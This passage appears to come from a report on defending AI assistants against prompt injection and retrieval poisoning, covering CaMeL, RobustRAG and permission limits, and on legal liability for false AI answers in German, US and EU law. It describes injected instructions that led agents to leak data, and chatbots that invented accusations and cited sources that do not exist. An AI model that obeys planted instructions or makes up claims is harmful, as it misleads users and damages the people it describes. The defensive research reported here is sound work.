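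Opus 5 did better still. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5's browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 calls it the company's most robust model so far on an external prompt-injection benchmark.

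OpenAI's results were more mixed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when an attack came directly through the chat but failed more often when it came through tools or outside content. Because each company chooses its own tests, these results can't show whose models are safest.

The true rate of successful attacks may be above zero even if none succeeds in 129 scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks an agent will meet, a true rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in 20, since 0.977¹²⁹ ≈ 0.05. Real attackers also change their methods, and *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks adapted to each defence have defeated many published defences.

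### How CaMeL separates the plan from outside text

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, fixes the plan before any outside text arrives, so it doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a repair shop's latest quote in their email and send a summary to their partner, Sam.

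1. A planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that finds the email, summarises it and sends the summary to Sam.
2. The software runs the program. It fetches the email and stores the text where the planning model cannot see it.
3. Another model, which cannot use any tools, reads the email and writes the summary.
4. The software keeps a label on each piece of data, recording where it came from and who may read it. The summary inherits the email's label.
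5. Before sending anything, the software checks the label against a policy. It sends the summary only if Sam may read it.

If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox, only the model without tools reads it, and that model can't forward anything. Outside text can't add steps to the plan, but it can still affect which steps run. For example, if the program asks the user for approval only when the quote exceeds $200, a falsely low price in the email could cause it to skip the approval.

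*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) sets out the theory behind such labels. One label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and another marks who may read it. A summary of several documents is untrusted if any of them is, and only people who may read all of them may read the summary. For example, if the user and Sam may read the quote, and the user and an accountant may read a bank statement, only the user may read a summary of both.

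*Flowsh* (2026), a newer design, uses the same labels and describes a way to relax the rule about readers. The software may also send private data to somebody new if it can guarantee that no untrusted data influenced the decision. The user could then share a bank statement with a new accountant, but a web page could not make the assistant share it.

CaMeL depends on the tool descriptions being safe, because the planning model reads them before writing the program. A harmful description like those in *MCPTox* could corrupt the plan, so the developer still needs to vet each tool before connecting it.

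### What CaMeL blocks and what it costs

*AgentDojo* (2024) is a widely used test of such defences. Its 97 ordinary tasks involve office work, Slack messages, banking and travel. It also has 629 cases in which outside content contains an injected instruction. A good defence should block these instructions and still let the assistant finish the tasks.

Ma and colleagues tested CaMeL on the banking, Slack and travel tasks.

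| Model | Successful attacks: without / with CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed: without / with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 58.6% / 0.0% | 66.7% / 26.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.9% / 1.8% | 77.2% / 52.6% |

The newer model was less vulnerable to attack and lost less useful work under CaMeL, but more tasks went unfinished for each attack prevented. If one task in 1,000 met an attack like those in the test, then over 100,000 tasks CaMeL would prevent about five successful attacks on GPT-5.4 mini and leave about 24,600 more tasks unfinished. CaMeL would be worth using only if the average successful attack did as much harm as about 4,800 unfinished tasks. That might be true for an assistant that controls a company's bank account, but it is unlikely for one that looks up printer parts.

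Other tests found a similar drop in completed tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks on the full benchmark but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw's own design completed 59 and let few attacks through. This design keeps the usual loop in which the model reads each tool's result before choosing its next step.

Some tasks fail because they conflict with the policies themselves. One AgentDojo task asks the assistant to pay a bill stored in a file, so the file has to supply the amount and the account. A strict policy blocks the payment because the recipient comes from untrusted data. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with its data-flow policies switched on. The paper's own system, Randori, completed roughly twice as many, partly because it allows explicit exceptions to the policies, but these exceptions also let some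 attacks succeed. Asking the user to confirm a payment is a similar remedy, but it helps only if the user checks the account number.

Attacks on undefended systems also succeed more often when the user's request is vague. Ma and colleagues found that attacks on an unprotected GPT-4o mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside content, for example by asking the assistant to do everything on an online to-do list. For two more specific kinds of request, the rates were 63.9% and 43.3%.

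CaMeL also needs more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, with GPT-4o, it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median AgentDojo task. The increase can be larger for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, because the plan has to cover many possible situations in advance. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), output on 17 such tasks rose from about 13,000 tokens to 456,000, although the protected runs allowed five attempts per task.

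The planning model also needs the format of a tool's results before it receives any. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these formats to the tool descriptions in both of their benchmarks. The developer of a printer assistant would need the same information from the warranty database's operator, and the plan could fail if the operator changed the format without warning.

### When protected agents work together

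Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents. Across five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it. The researchers switched off CaMeL's data-flow policies, so the result measures only the benefit of fixing the plan in advance. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, although the researchers warn that stronger attacks might succeed.

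All the attacks that got past CaMeL crossed from one agent to another. In a separate demonstration, a team of agents broke CaMeL's rules even though each agent followed them. A company's database contained a planted instruction. Neither the agent that fetched the data nor the manager agent acted on it, but the manager included the text in its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions and emailed job applicants' details to an outsider.

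Under mild assumptions about the requests agents can handle, the researchers prove that this weakness exists in any team of the kind they studied if one of its tools returns untrusted data. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and outside data to the next agent separately, and no attack in the benchmark succeeded against it. On a different set of 112 professional tasks, individual CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, individual CaMeL lowered the rate by 13.4 points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by less than one point more.

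A developer can adopt multi-CaMeL for its own agents, but the method also requires agents run by other companies to keep the two channels apart. Partial versions of CaMeL may not protect as well as the full system. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified control based on CaMeL's central principle on agents that type commands into a computer, and attack success barely changed. Because the test did not use the full system, the result is not evidence against CaMeL itself.

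### Limiting permissions

Developers can also apply the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five levels at which they can apply it. The table shows these levels for an assistant that books printer repairs.

| Level | Example of a limit |
|---|---|
| Tool list | The model can see the booking tool but not the payment tool |
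| Individual call | It can book only after the user has chosen a time |
| Inputs | It can book only for this user's printer |
| Returned data | The tool returns free times without other customers' names |
| Delegation | A helper agent can look up times but cannot book |

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that agents often have access to every tool, whether or not the task needs it. Models don't reliably choose the safest tool themselves. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privileges than necessary in over 30% of cases.

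In *The Same Zero* (2026), removing tools from the list on AgentDojo's banking tasks cut the attack success rate from 4.3% to zero, but it also cut utility from 86.6% to 25.0%. A finer check on tool calls let 0.5% of attacks succeed and kept utility at 79.7%. The three successful attacks all changed the user's password. The check also looked for a field called "recipient", but AgentDojo's email tool calls it "recipients", so a small difference in a tool's design can leave an input unchecked.

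Writing permissions by hand for every request would take too long, so *Progent* (2025) has a language model write them from the user's request. A second prompt has a model decide whether a tool's result requires updating them. Ma and colleagues found that Progent lowered the completion rate on ordinary tasks by at most seven percentage points. But in the command-line tests in *INFUSE*, it cut utility by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. A likely reason is that a booking tool has only a few inputs to restrict, while a command line can do almost anything, so it is harder to predict which commands a task will need.

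*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) presents a design that blocked every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark when the researchers supplied ideal permissions for each task. This shows that software can enforce good permissions, but it doesn't show that a developer or a model can write them. Permissions that are too narrow stop legitimate work, and permissions that are too broad can allow an attack. Developers therefore need to measure wrongly blocked actions, delays and requests for approval as well as successful attacks.

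### Answering from each page separately

Limits on actions don't help the assistant decide which page to rely on. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which limits how much any one page can change the answer. An ordinary assistant puts all the retrieved pages into one input, so one bad page can affect how the model interprets the others. RobustRAG has the model answer from each page separately, or reply that it doesn't know, and then combines the answers.

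Combining the answers from separate pages is simple for multiple-choice questions, because the software can count votes. With free text, the same answer can appear in different words, such as "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest". RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords, counts each one at most once per page and discards the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the pages again. For longer answers, another version adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token when it reads each page separately. No probability can exceed 1, so a bad page can add at most 1 to any token's total.

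The voting version has a simple guarantee. Suppose the leading answer has a votes, the runner-up has b, and an attacker alters k pages. The attacker does most damage by changing pages that supported the leader into pages that support the runner-up. Each such change takes one vote from the leader and gives one to its rival, so the leader still wins if:

a − k > b + k, or equivalently a − b > 2k

The leading answer is therefore safe if it is ahead by more than 2k votes. Take ten pages that vote 7 to 2, with one abstention, so the lead is five:

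| Pages altered | Worst possible result | Is the leading answer safe? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 to 3 | Yes |
| 2 | 5 to 4 | Yes |
| 3 | 4 to 5 | Not guaranteed |

An attacker who alters three pages reverses the result only if all three had supported the leading answer. If the attacker alters two pages that supported it and the page that abstained, the vote is tied at 5 to 5.

The condition is different if the attacker adds pages that push the lowest-ranked ones out of the search results. The leading answer is then safe if it is ahead by more than k among the original pages that remain. For example, if the two opposing pages and the abstaining page ranked lowest, three new pages would replace them, and the leading answer would still win by 7 to 3.

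Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on sets of up to 100 questions, with ten pages from Google Search for each question. On one set of short-answer questions, Mistral 7B answered 71% correctly with RobustRAG and 69% without it. For 38% of the questions, the researchers could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever an attacker put in one injected page. This figure is a lower limit on accuracy under such an attack. In simulated attacks on the same questions, the system answered 72% correctly.

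Across the simulated attacks on Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, RobustRAG gave the attacker's chosen answer at most 15% of the time, compared with 37% to 100% for the ordinary system. It took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long to answer. It also wrote somewhat worse biographies, which need details from several pages. The researchers left for future work the questions that require combining facts from different pages. These are old models, so the exact figures may not apply to current assistants, but the voting guarantee doesn't depend on the model's ability.

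### Copied falsehoods

The guarantee depends on the number of false pages, even if one person is behind them all. If five of the ten pages copy one fraudster's telephone number, k is five. Xiang and colleagues found that their guarantee disappeared at this point, because it assumes that reliable pages outnumber false ones. As with the earlier assume-guarantee bound, the developer has to allow for the chance that this assumption fails.

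Creating enough copies to exceed the limit can be cheap. Liu and colleagues spent $14 and had 13 posts on five sites within half an hour. Honest publishers can also exceed the limit by accident, for example if several directories copy an outdated support number from one database.

A developer could give each publisher one vote, or group pages that share distinctive wording. This would reduce the influence of 13 similar posts, but five sites with different owners and rewritten text might still count as five sources. For a support number, giving more weight to the manufacturer's own page would help, since a directory usually has to get the number from somewhere else.

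### Checking suppliers before using them

An approved source list keeps unknown pages out of the vote. In the field test by Guerra and colleagues, planted pages influenced or appeared among the sources of about 156 answers. Roughly 55 of those involved pages on new sites, and the other 101 involved pages on an established site, so a simple rule excluding new sites would have removed about a third of these cases. This is only a rough estimate because the researchers chose how many pages to put on each kind of site and did not test the rule itself.

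Many well-known sites let ordinary users publish, so a developer that puts one on its list of approved sites also approves posts by people it has never checked. Approving only particular sections or verified accounts would be better, though a search service that filters only by web domain may not allow this.

A developer can look up tools in a registry, which records who publishes each tool and which versions exist. A digital signature can confirm that a file came from the holder of a particular key and hasn't been changed since it was signed. Signatures help against impostors and altered downloads, but they don't show that a tool is harmless, because a dishonest publisher can sign a harmful update.

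Pinning the version would have kept out the harmful Postmark update, but it also delays security fixes until the developer approves them. When a tool runs on its operator's server, the developer can only save a copy of the tool's description and watch for changes to it. This would not reveal a change to the tool's code.

AgentDojo can't measure the benefit of registries, signatures or fixed versions, because its tools come with the benchmark. A suitable test would give some developers these safeguards and others none, then count harmful updates and delayed repairs in both groups.

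Search companies' spam rules can protect every assistant that uses their results, including assistants from small developers with no vetting staff. How much spam the rules keep out is unclear, because Google's guide gives no figures and Dong and colleagues' count of content farms cannot be compared with a count from before the rules.

### Blocked actions and false claims

Limiting an assistant's actions does not stop it from passing on false information. Suppose a user asks a CaMeL assistant for a printer company's support number. The plan is to search the web, extract the number and show it to the user. If the search returns a fraudster's page, the model without tools copies the false number, and the software displays it. The assistant breaks no policy, because every step follows the plan and the user is allowed to read a public web page, but the user is harmed when they call the number.

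CaMeL's labels could still be useful because they record that the number came from an untrusted page, which the assistant could tell the user. But to find out whether the number is right, the assistant needs a better source or several independent ones. An assistant that can both act and answer questions therefore needs limits on its actions and checks on its sources.

One objection to strict source rules is that they favour established publishers, which is largely true of fixed lists. A list of 100 approved sites would exclude most small ones, including a new repair site that might be the first to publish a changed number. The assistant would also send readers to approved sites, which could make it harder for newcomers to become known.

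Developers can reduce this disadvantage by judging sources on whether they are in a position to know a fact, rather than on how famous they are. A two-person printer company is a better source for its own support number than a national newspaper. Developers can also apply the strictest rules only to claims that could cost users money or harm their health, and search more widely for questions such as which printer is quietest. Limits on actions don't favour large publishers if the system treats every web page as untrusted.

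New sites would still face some disadvantage, because if every site had an equal vote, a fraudster could win by opening more sites. A developer can measure how much useful information its rules exclude by regularly checking a sample of excluded pages and counting how many had a correct answer that the approved sources lacked.

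## Who is responsible under court decisions, statutes and contracts

Even a well-protected assistant will give some wrong answers, which can harm the people who act on them or the people they describe. Courts have only begun to decide who must bear the loss. The most relevant rulings date from 2024 or later and come from tribunals and lower courts. None concerned a developer that rented its model and search engine from other companies.

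### The problem of many hands

In 1980, the political scientist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands". When many officials contribute to a government decision, it can be hard to find anyone responsible for the result, because each did only a small part and may have done it reasonably well. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, since large programs also have many authors.

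In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), Cobbe, Veale and Singh argue that AI services make the problem harder. The many hands now often belong to separate companies, linked by contracts and flows of data, and the product works only while they all keep supplying their parts. A company may know its own suppliers but not its suppliers' suppliers, a limit that Cobbe and colleagues call the accountability horizon. For example, the small firm behind the printer assistant knows which search service it rents, but not who wrote the forum post that the service returned.

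### Developer, source or both

One answer is to hold the assistant developer responsible for the whole output. Users deal with the developer's product and rarely know which search engine or model is behind it. The developer chose to give them a single answer instead of a list of links, and it earns money from that choice. It is also best placed to save the queries, page text and model version needed to trace an error to a component. Many victims would have to give up their claims if they had to prove which component failed.

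Making the developer pay for losses also gives it a reason to prevent them. Suppose a yearly check of support numbers costs €5,000 and would stop ten users from losing €800 each. The check is worth buying because it prevents €8,000 of losses, but a developer that bears none of those losses would spend €5,000 and save nothing. A developer that bears them can buy the check, take out insurance or bargain with its suppliers more easily than an individual user can.

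The drawback is that the developer would also pay for errors it could not have caught. To avoid those payments, it might refuse questions about small companies or rely only on famous publishers. Small developers might leave the market to companies that can afford the claims.

Others would hold the original source responsible and treat the assistant as an intermediary. Whoever wrote the page made the false statement and usually knows best whether it is true. A correction to the page eventually reaches every assistant that reads it. The law has often given bookshops and search engines some protection as intermediaries, because nobody could run them while checking everything they carry. Another argument is that holding assistant developers responsible could restrict free speech. If a company threatens to sue over a truthful bad review, the reviewer may stand by it, but an assistant developer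 has little reason to defend a stranger's words and may suppress them.

Holding the source responsible works well when the system accurately quotes an identifiable publisher. It does not cover synthesis errors, because no source made the statement. It gives victims little recourse if the source is an anonymous fraudster, and it can be unfair to honest sources, such as someone who posted a correct support number on a forum in 2019 and never promised to keep it up to date.

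Responsibility could instead depend on control and knowledge. Each party would be responsible for the faults it could reasonably have prevented, and would be held to a stricter standard once it knew about them. The search company would be responsible if it kept ranking a page that people had reported as a scam, and the developer if it ignored complaints about its system's answers. This approach fits the supply chains that Cobbe and colleagues describe, and it gives every company a reason to improve its own part.

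But a rule based on knowledge can reward a company for making complaints difficult. Dividing the blame also takes evidence and lawyers, and an €800 loss doesn't justify suing five companies. Many legal systems address this with joint and several liability, which lets a victim claim the whole loss from any one of the responsible parties, who can then recover the others' shares from them. The user can then sue the developer, while control and knowledge determine who finally pays. That combination is more convincing than any of the three positions alone, although the developer has to cover the others' shares if they can't pay.

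### An airline and its own chatbot

In the simplest case, one company owns the whole system. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the discount after buying a ticket, but it linked to a page on the same website with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow this.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for inaccurate information from its chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, said this implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The chatbot's link to the correct page did not excuse the airline, because the customer had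 no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. The tribunal awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and Air Canada controlled both the chatbot and the page it contradicted. Of these rulings, this one is still the closest to the printer example, because the victim was a user who relied on a wrong answer. In the German and American cases that follow, the claimants objected to what an assistant told other people.

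### The Munich judgment

LG München I (2026), decided by a regional court in Munich on 28 May, concerned Google's AI Overviews. The claimants were a publisher and one of its subsidiaries. In January 2026, a search for the publisher's name with "Betrugsmasche" (scam), a word Google's autocomplete had suggested, produced an overview that began by answering yes. It said the publisher was known for dubious business practices, linked it to other companies, described subscription traps and advised readers what to do. The first source listed was a law firm's warning about a different business, which did not mention the claimants.

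The publishers complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, which they then used. On 10 February, a search still produced a similar overview. On 24 February, Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

Google's main defence was that it runs a search engine, which automatically displays other people's information. German law distinguishes a direct interferer, whose own conduct causes the harm, from an indirect one, who contributes to harm caused by someone else. Google argued that it was at most an indirect interferer, and so liable only after learning of an obvious violation, and that the complaints had not shown one. It also argued that users could see from the links that the content came from others, that customers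 had complained about the publisher online, and that the disputed text no longer appeared.

LG München I held that Google was a direct interferer, for several reasons:

- **Own wording.** The overview did more than display results. It confirmed the user's suspicion, arranged the material under its own headings and added advice. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence the algorithms behind it.
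- **Claims found in no source.** None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the dubious companies. The court gave this point the most weight.
- **Ability to check.** A search engine cannot investigate every page it lists, but Google could compare its own overview with the pages underneath it, without contacting their owners.
- **The gap in remedies.** The publishers could not sue the linked sites over a statement that those sites had never made. If Google were liable only for obvious violations, victims of less obvious ones would have nobody to stop.

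Germany's Federal Court of Justice had earlier limited the duties of search engines, partly because people could not use the internet without them. The Munich court reasoned that ordinary links already make the internet usable, so overviews are convenient but not essential. It also rejected the argument that users can check the links. A newspaper is liable for a false front-page headline even if the article inside corrects it, and an overview likewise makes a complete statement that most readers have no reason to verify. The court added that overviews would lose much of their value if everybody had to check every link.

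A company of Google's size could realistically check disputed overviews against the pages they cite. In their audit, Seo and colleagues used a small model to compare hundreds of thousands of citations with the cited pages. A similar check would probably have shown that the law firm's article was about someone else.

The judgment is narrower than some accounts suggest. It orders Google to stop making the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, but awards no damages. It does not decide whether Google must check an overview before anyone complains, because the publishers had complained. The publishers lost on two points, one of which concerned a statement that they worked with a debt-collection company. The court did not consider that statement damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers had not shown that it was false.

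### The Berlin judgment

Four days later, a Berlin court rejected a claim over the same kind of product in LG Berlin II (2026). A perfume company objected to AI answers that named cheaper imitations of its perfumes and linked to their sellers. It argued that Google was using its trademarks to advertise the imitations.

Under EU trademark law, a company "uses" a mark only if it actively controls the use and the mark forms part of its own commercial communication. The court found that Google met neither condition. It held that the AI's answer depended on which published information matched the query, that nothing suggested Google favoured its advertisers, and that a reasonably attentive user would see the text as a new format for search results. It also rejected an unfair-competition claim because a search engine and a perfume seller do not compete.

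The law firm SKW Schwarz argues in *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) that the two judgments are compatible, because the Berlin answers largely stayed within the linked results while the Munich overview went beyond them. The different areas of law also matter, since a statement can damage a reputation without using a trademark.

This explains the different outcomes but not all of the reasoning. The Munich court held Google responsible partly because of its influence over its algorithms, while LG Berlin II found that Google had no decisive influence on the content. The Berlin court also thought that users would not expect Google to create its own content, even if the AI did not refer to its sources, whereas the Munich court thought that readers would take the overview as a complete statement in itself. The courts therefore disagreed about how people understand AI answers, which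 a survey of users could help to settle.

Google plans to appeal against the Munich ruling, which it says concerns "specific and narrow errors" (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). No appeal by the perfume company has been reported. Both cases were applications for interim orders, and under German procedure such cases can be appealed to a higher regional court but not to the Federal Court of Justice.

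The Federal Court of Justice may address the question through another case. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, lists rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that also support liability for AI output, and reports that the Hamm court gave permission to appeal there. Vetrugno sees the German courts as converging and concludes that any company that offers a generative system to the public is now responsible for what the system says. However, the list leaves out Berlin, and a few decisions under different statutes are not enough to establish so broad a rule.

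### What Munich means for inherited errors

The Munich overview made mostly synthesis errors, so much of the court's reasoning may not apply when an assistant accurately repeats a false page.

| Reason for holding Google liable | If the assistant repeats a page's falsehood |
|---|---|
| The AI wrote its own text | Still applies, unless the assistant only quotes |
| The claims appear in no source | Does not apply |
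| Google could compare the answer with its sources | The comparison would find nothing wrong |
| The victim cannot sue a source | The victim can, if the source is identifiable |
| Search works without overviews | Still applies |

A later part of the judgment deals with claims in the overview that may have come from a source, namely that the publisher kept demanding payment from customers who had already paid and failed to unlock digital content they had bought. Google pointed to customer reviews with similar complaints. LG München I replied that a few reviews by unknown people did not show that the claims were true, and that Google had not shown that it or its AI had checked them. Because the claims could seriously damage a business, Google had to provide evidence for them. The court also held that Google had adopted the claims by putting them into its own words, which did not appear in the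 reviews.

On this reasoning, a developer could be liable when its assistant paraphrases an error from a source. An answer that says "three reviewers complain that they paid twice" should be safer than one that says "the company charges customers twice". This resembles the earlier distinction between reporting what a page contains and vouching for it. But the court did not have to rule on answers that only quote or clearly attribute a claim, where the Berlin approach would favour the developer.

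The reasoning also applies less well to a small developer than to Google, which owned the search engine, the model and the display. A firm that rents its model cannot change the algorithms, and it may not be able to compare an answer with its sources if the search supplier encrypts the page text. A court could still hold the firm responsible because it chose to offer the assistant under its own name, but neither German court had to consider such a firm.

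### Section 230 and the Starbuck case

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a person defames someone on Facebook, the victim can sue that person but generally not Meta. The protection does not cover information that the service created or developed "in whole or in part".

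Several commentators think this exception covers AI answers. Pete Furlong, a policy researcher at the Center for Humane Technology who worked on a case against Character.AI, told Fortune (2025) that the protection "almost certainly" does not extend to AI-generated content, though no court had settled the point. Reason reports that Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law as a congressman, takes a similar view. The Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that the protection should not apply if the false claim did not exist in any form before the chatbot made it.

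That last argument covers synthesis errors. A developer whose assistant quotes a false page word for word has a better case for protection, because someone else provided the information. Paraphrase falls between the two, because the more an assistant selects, combines and rewords its sources, the easier it is to argue that it helped develop the result. The Munich court reasoned similarly under German law.

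Recent rulings point in this direction but do not decide the question for search assistants. A 2026 post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, describes two cases against Meta. In *Bouck*, the court rejected the Section 230 defence because Meta's generative AI had allegedly contributed to the text of advertisements. In *Suddeth*, the defence succeeded because the plaintiffs complained about how Meta's algorithms had spread the content. The *Bouck* plaintiffs later lost because federal securities law overrode their claims. A company that loses Section 230 protection can therefore be sued, but is not necessarily liable.

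The lawsuit itself can be expensive. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, Cope (2026) reports that a federal appeals court refused to let Meta appeal immediately after a lower court denied it Section 230 protection. Companies in that position may have to go through the whole case before they can appeal. In *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230*, the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson (2026) says courts are increasingly reluctant to apply the protection at the start of cases involving generative AI.

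On 24 July, the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google (*Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). Google had not relied on Section 230 in its request for dismissal. Starbuck's complaint lists 22 false statements by Google's AI between August and October 2025, including invented sexual assault accusations and an invented criminal record. It also alleges that the AI made up the sources it cited. If so, these were synthesis errors, and Google could not blame an outside author for them.

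Google argued that Starbuck had not adequately alleged that anyone else received the statements, that they caused damage, or that Google acted with "actual malice". Public figures in the United States must prove actual malice, which means the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. When the defendant is a company, the people responsible for the publication must have had that knowledge or been reckless. This requirement is hard to apply to AI output because no employee reads most answers before users do.

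Complaints may help to prove actual malice. Starbuck says that Google's legal department received complaint letters on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements were made. The judge held that if those letters reached the responsible people and they did nothing, this could be evidence of actual malice. As in Munich, a complaint that the company failed to act on strengthened the claimant's case.

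The ruling only allows the case to continue. At this stage, the court had to accept Starbuck's allegations as true, including some weak ones. One is that Google's AI generated an admission that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. The AI may have made up this admission too. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes the case as about Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, but Bard's 2023 statements are only background evidence.

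Google also relied on *Walters v. OpenAI*, a 2025 Georgia case that OpenAI won partly because ChatGPT had warned the user that it could be wrong. The Delaware Superior Court distinguished that case because the Georgia court had ruled after seeing evidence of what the user was shown, while the Delaware court had no evidence yet of Google's warnings. Warnings may therefore help Google later. They would probably help less under the Munich court's approach, since it did not think a reader's ability to check an answer excused a false one.

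### Component suppliers under the EU AI Act

Article 25 of the EU's AI Act deals directly with outside components, but only in high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess people's credit. The provider of such a system and any company that supplies it with tools, services, components or processes must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to meet its duties under the Act. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

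Suppose a company sells an assistant that ranks job applicants after searching the web for them. The company could use Article 25 to ask its search supplier for the page text for each search result, which it would need to investigate a complaint. The article would be much less useful against the owner of a web page, who has no contract with the company and may not know that the assistant exists.

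Article 25 also makes a firm the provider, with the provider's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or adapts a general assistant for a high-risk purpose. The original provider must then cooperate, unless it had clearly ruled out such a use.

The EU's "digital omnibus" amendments postponed these rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. Even once they apply, Article 25 does not determine whom a victim can sue, because it concerns cooperation between companies, not compensation. An ordinary printer assistant is not high-risk, so its developer would have to negotiate for the same access without the law's help.

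### Product liability and false information

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets a person harmed by a defective product claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The directive expressly includes software, whether on the user's device or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer.

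The maker of a defective component can also be liable if the component made the product defective and the product's manufacturer included it or agreed to its inclusion. A component can be a digital service that the product needs in order to work, so a rented model or search service could qualify. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim full compensation from any of them, and none of them can use a contract term to exclude its liability to the victim.

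The directive is less helpful when false information causes the harm. Under its introductory text, information is not a product, so the rules should not apply to the content of media files or e-books. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held under the old directive that wrong advice did not make a printed newspaper a defective product. The Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a skin reaction.

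A developer could argue that a wrong answer from an assistant is like wrong advice printed in a newspaper. The better counterargument is that the newspaper's paper and ink had nothing to do with the advice, whereas an assistant's software exists to produce answers. If the software regularly turns correct medical pages into answers that give dangerous doses, the fault lies in how the program works. This argument is strong for synthesis errors but weaker for inherited ones, where the source content was false and the software may have worked as designed. A user could still argue that people are entitled to expect an assistant not to rely on an anonymous post for a drug dose. No court has yet decided the question under the new directive.

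The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for work, but not purely financial losses. If a defective assistant leads one person to take a dangerous dose and another to pay a fraudster, the first may have a claim under the directive but the second does not.

### What supplier contracts leave uncovered

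Companies can divide losses among themselves by contract. A supplier of models or search typically does not promise accurate output and limits its liability to roughly what the customer paid it over the past year. It may also require the customer to cover claims arising from the customer's own product.

Under these terms, the developer of a compound system can have nobody to claim against, because an inherited or interaction error can occur even when every supplier does what it promised. The terms are still understandable, since a search company that charges a fraction of a cent per query can't insure every decision people make with the results.

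Contracts could fill part of this gap without making suppliers guarantee that everything they provide is true. A developer could ask for advance notice of changes to a model or ranking, access to the text behind disputed answers, and a deadline for dealing with reported scam pages. A supplier that missed that deadline would have broken a specific promise. Large customers may be able to negotiate such terms, but small firms usually have to accept the supplier's standard ones.

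### One printer-scam loss

Suppose a user in Germany asks the small firm's printer assistant for the manufacturer's support number. A fraudster has posted a false number on a well-known forum. The rented search service returns the post, the rented model copies the number accurately, and the assistant presents it as the manufacturer's. The user calls and pays €800 for a fake repair.

| Possible defendant | Why the user might sue | Main obstacle |
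|---|---|---|
| Fraudster | Deceived the user and took the money | May be anonymous or abroad |
| Forum | Published the post | EU law protects a host that did not know of the illegal content |
| Search supplier | Returned the post | Has no contract with the user and made no claim about the number |
| Model supplier | Its model wrote the answer | Has no contract with the user, and the model copied its source accurately |
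| Printer-help firm | Gave the user the number | The user must show a duty to take care and a failure to do so |
| Manufacturer | The scam used its name | Had no part in the answer, unless it offered the assistant itself |

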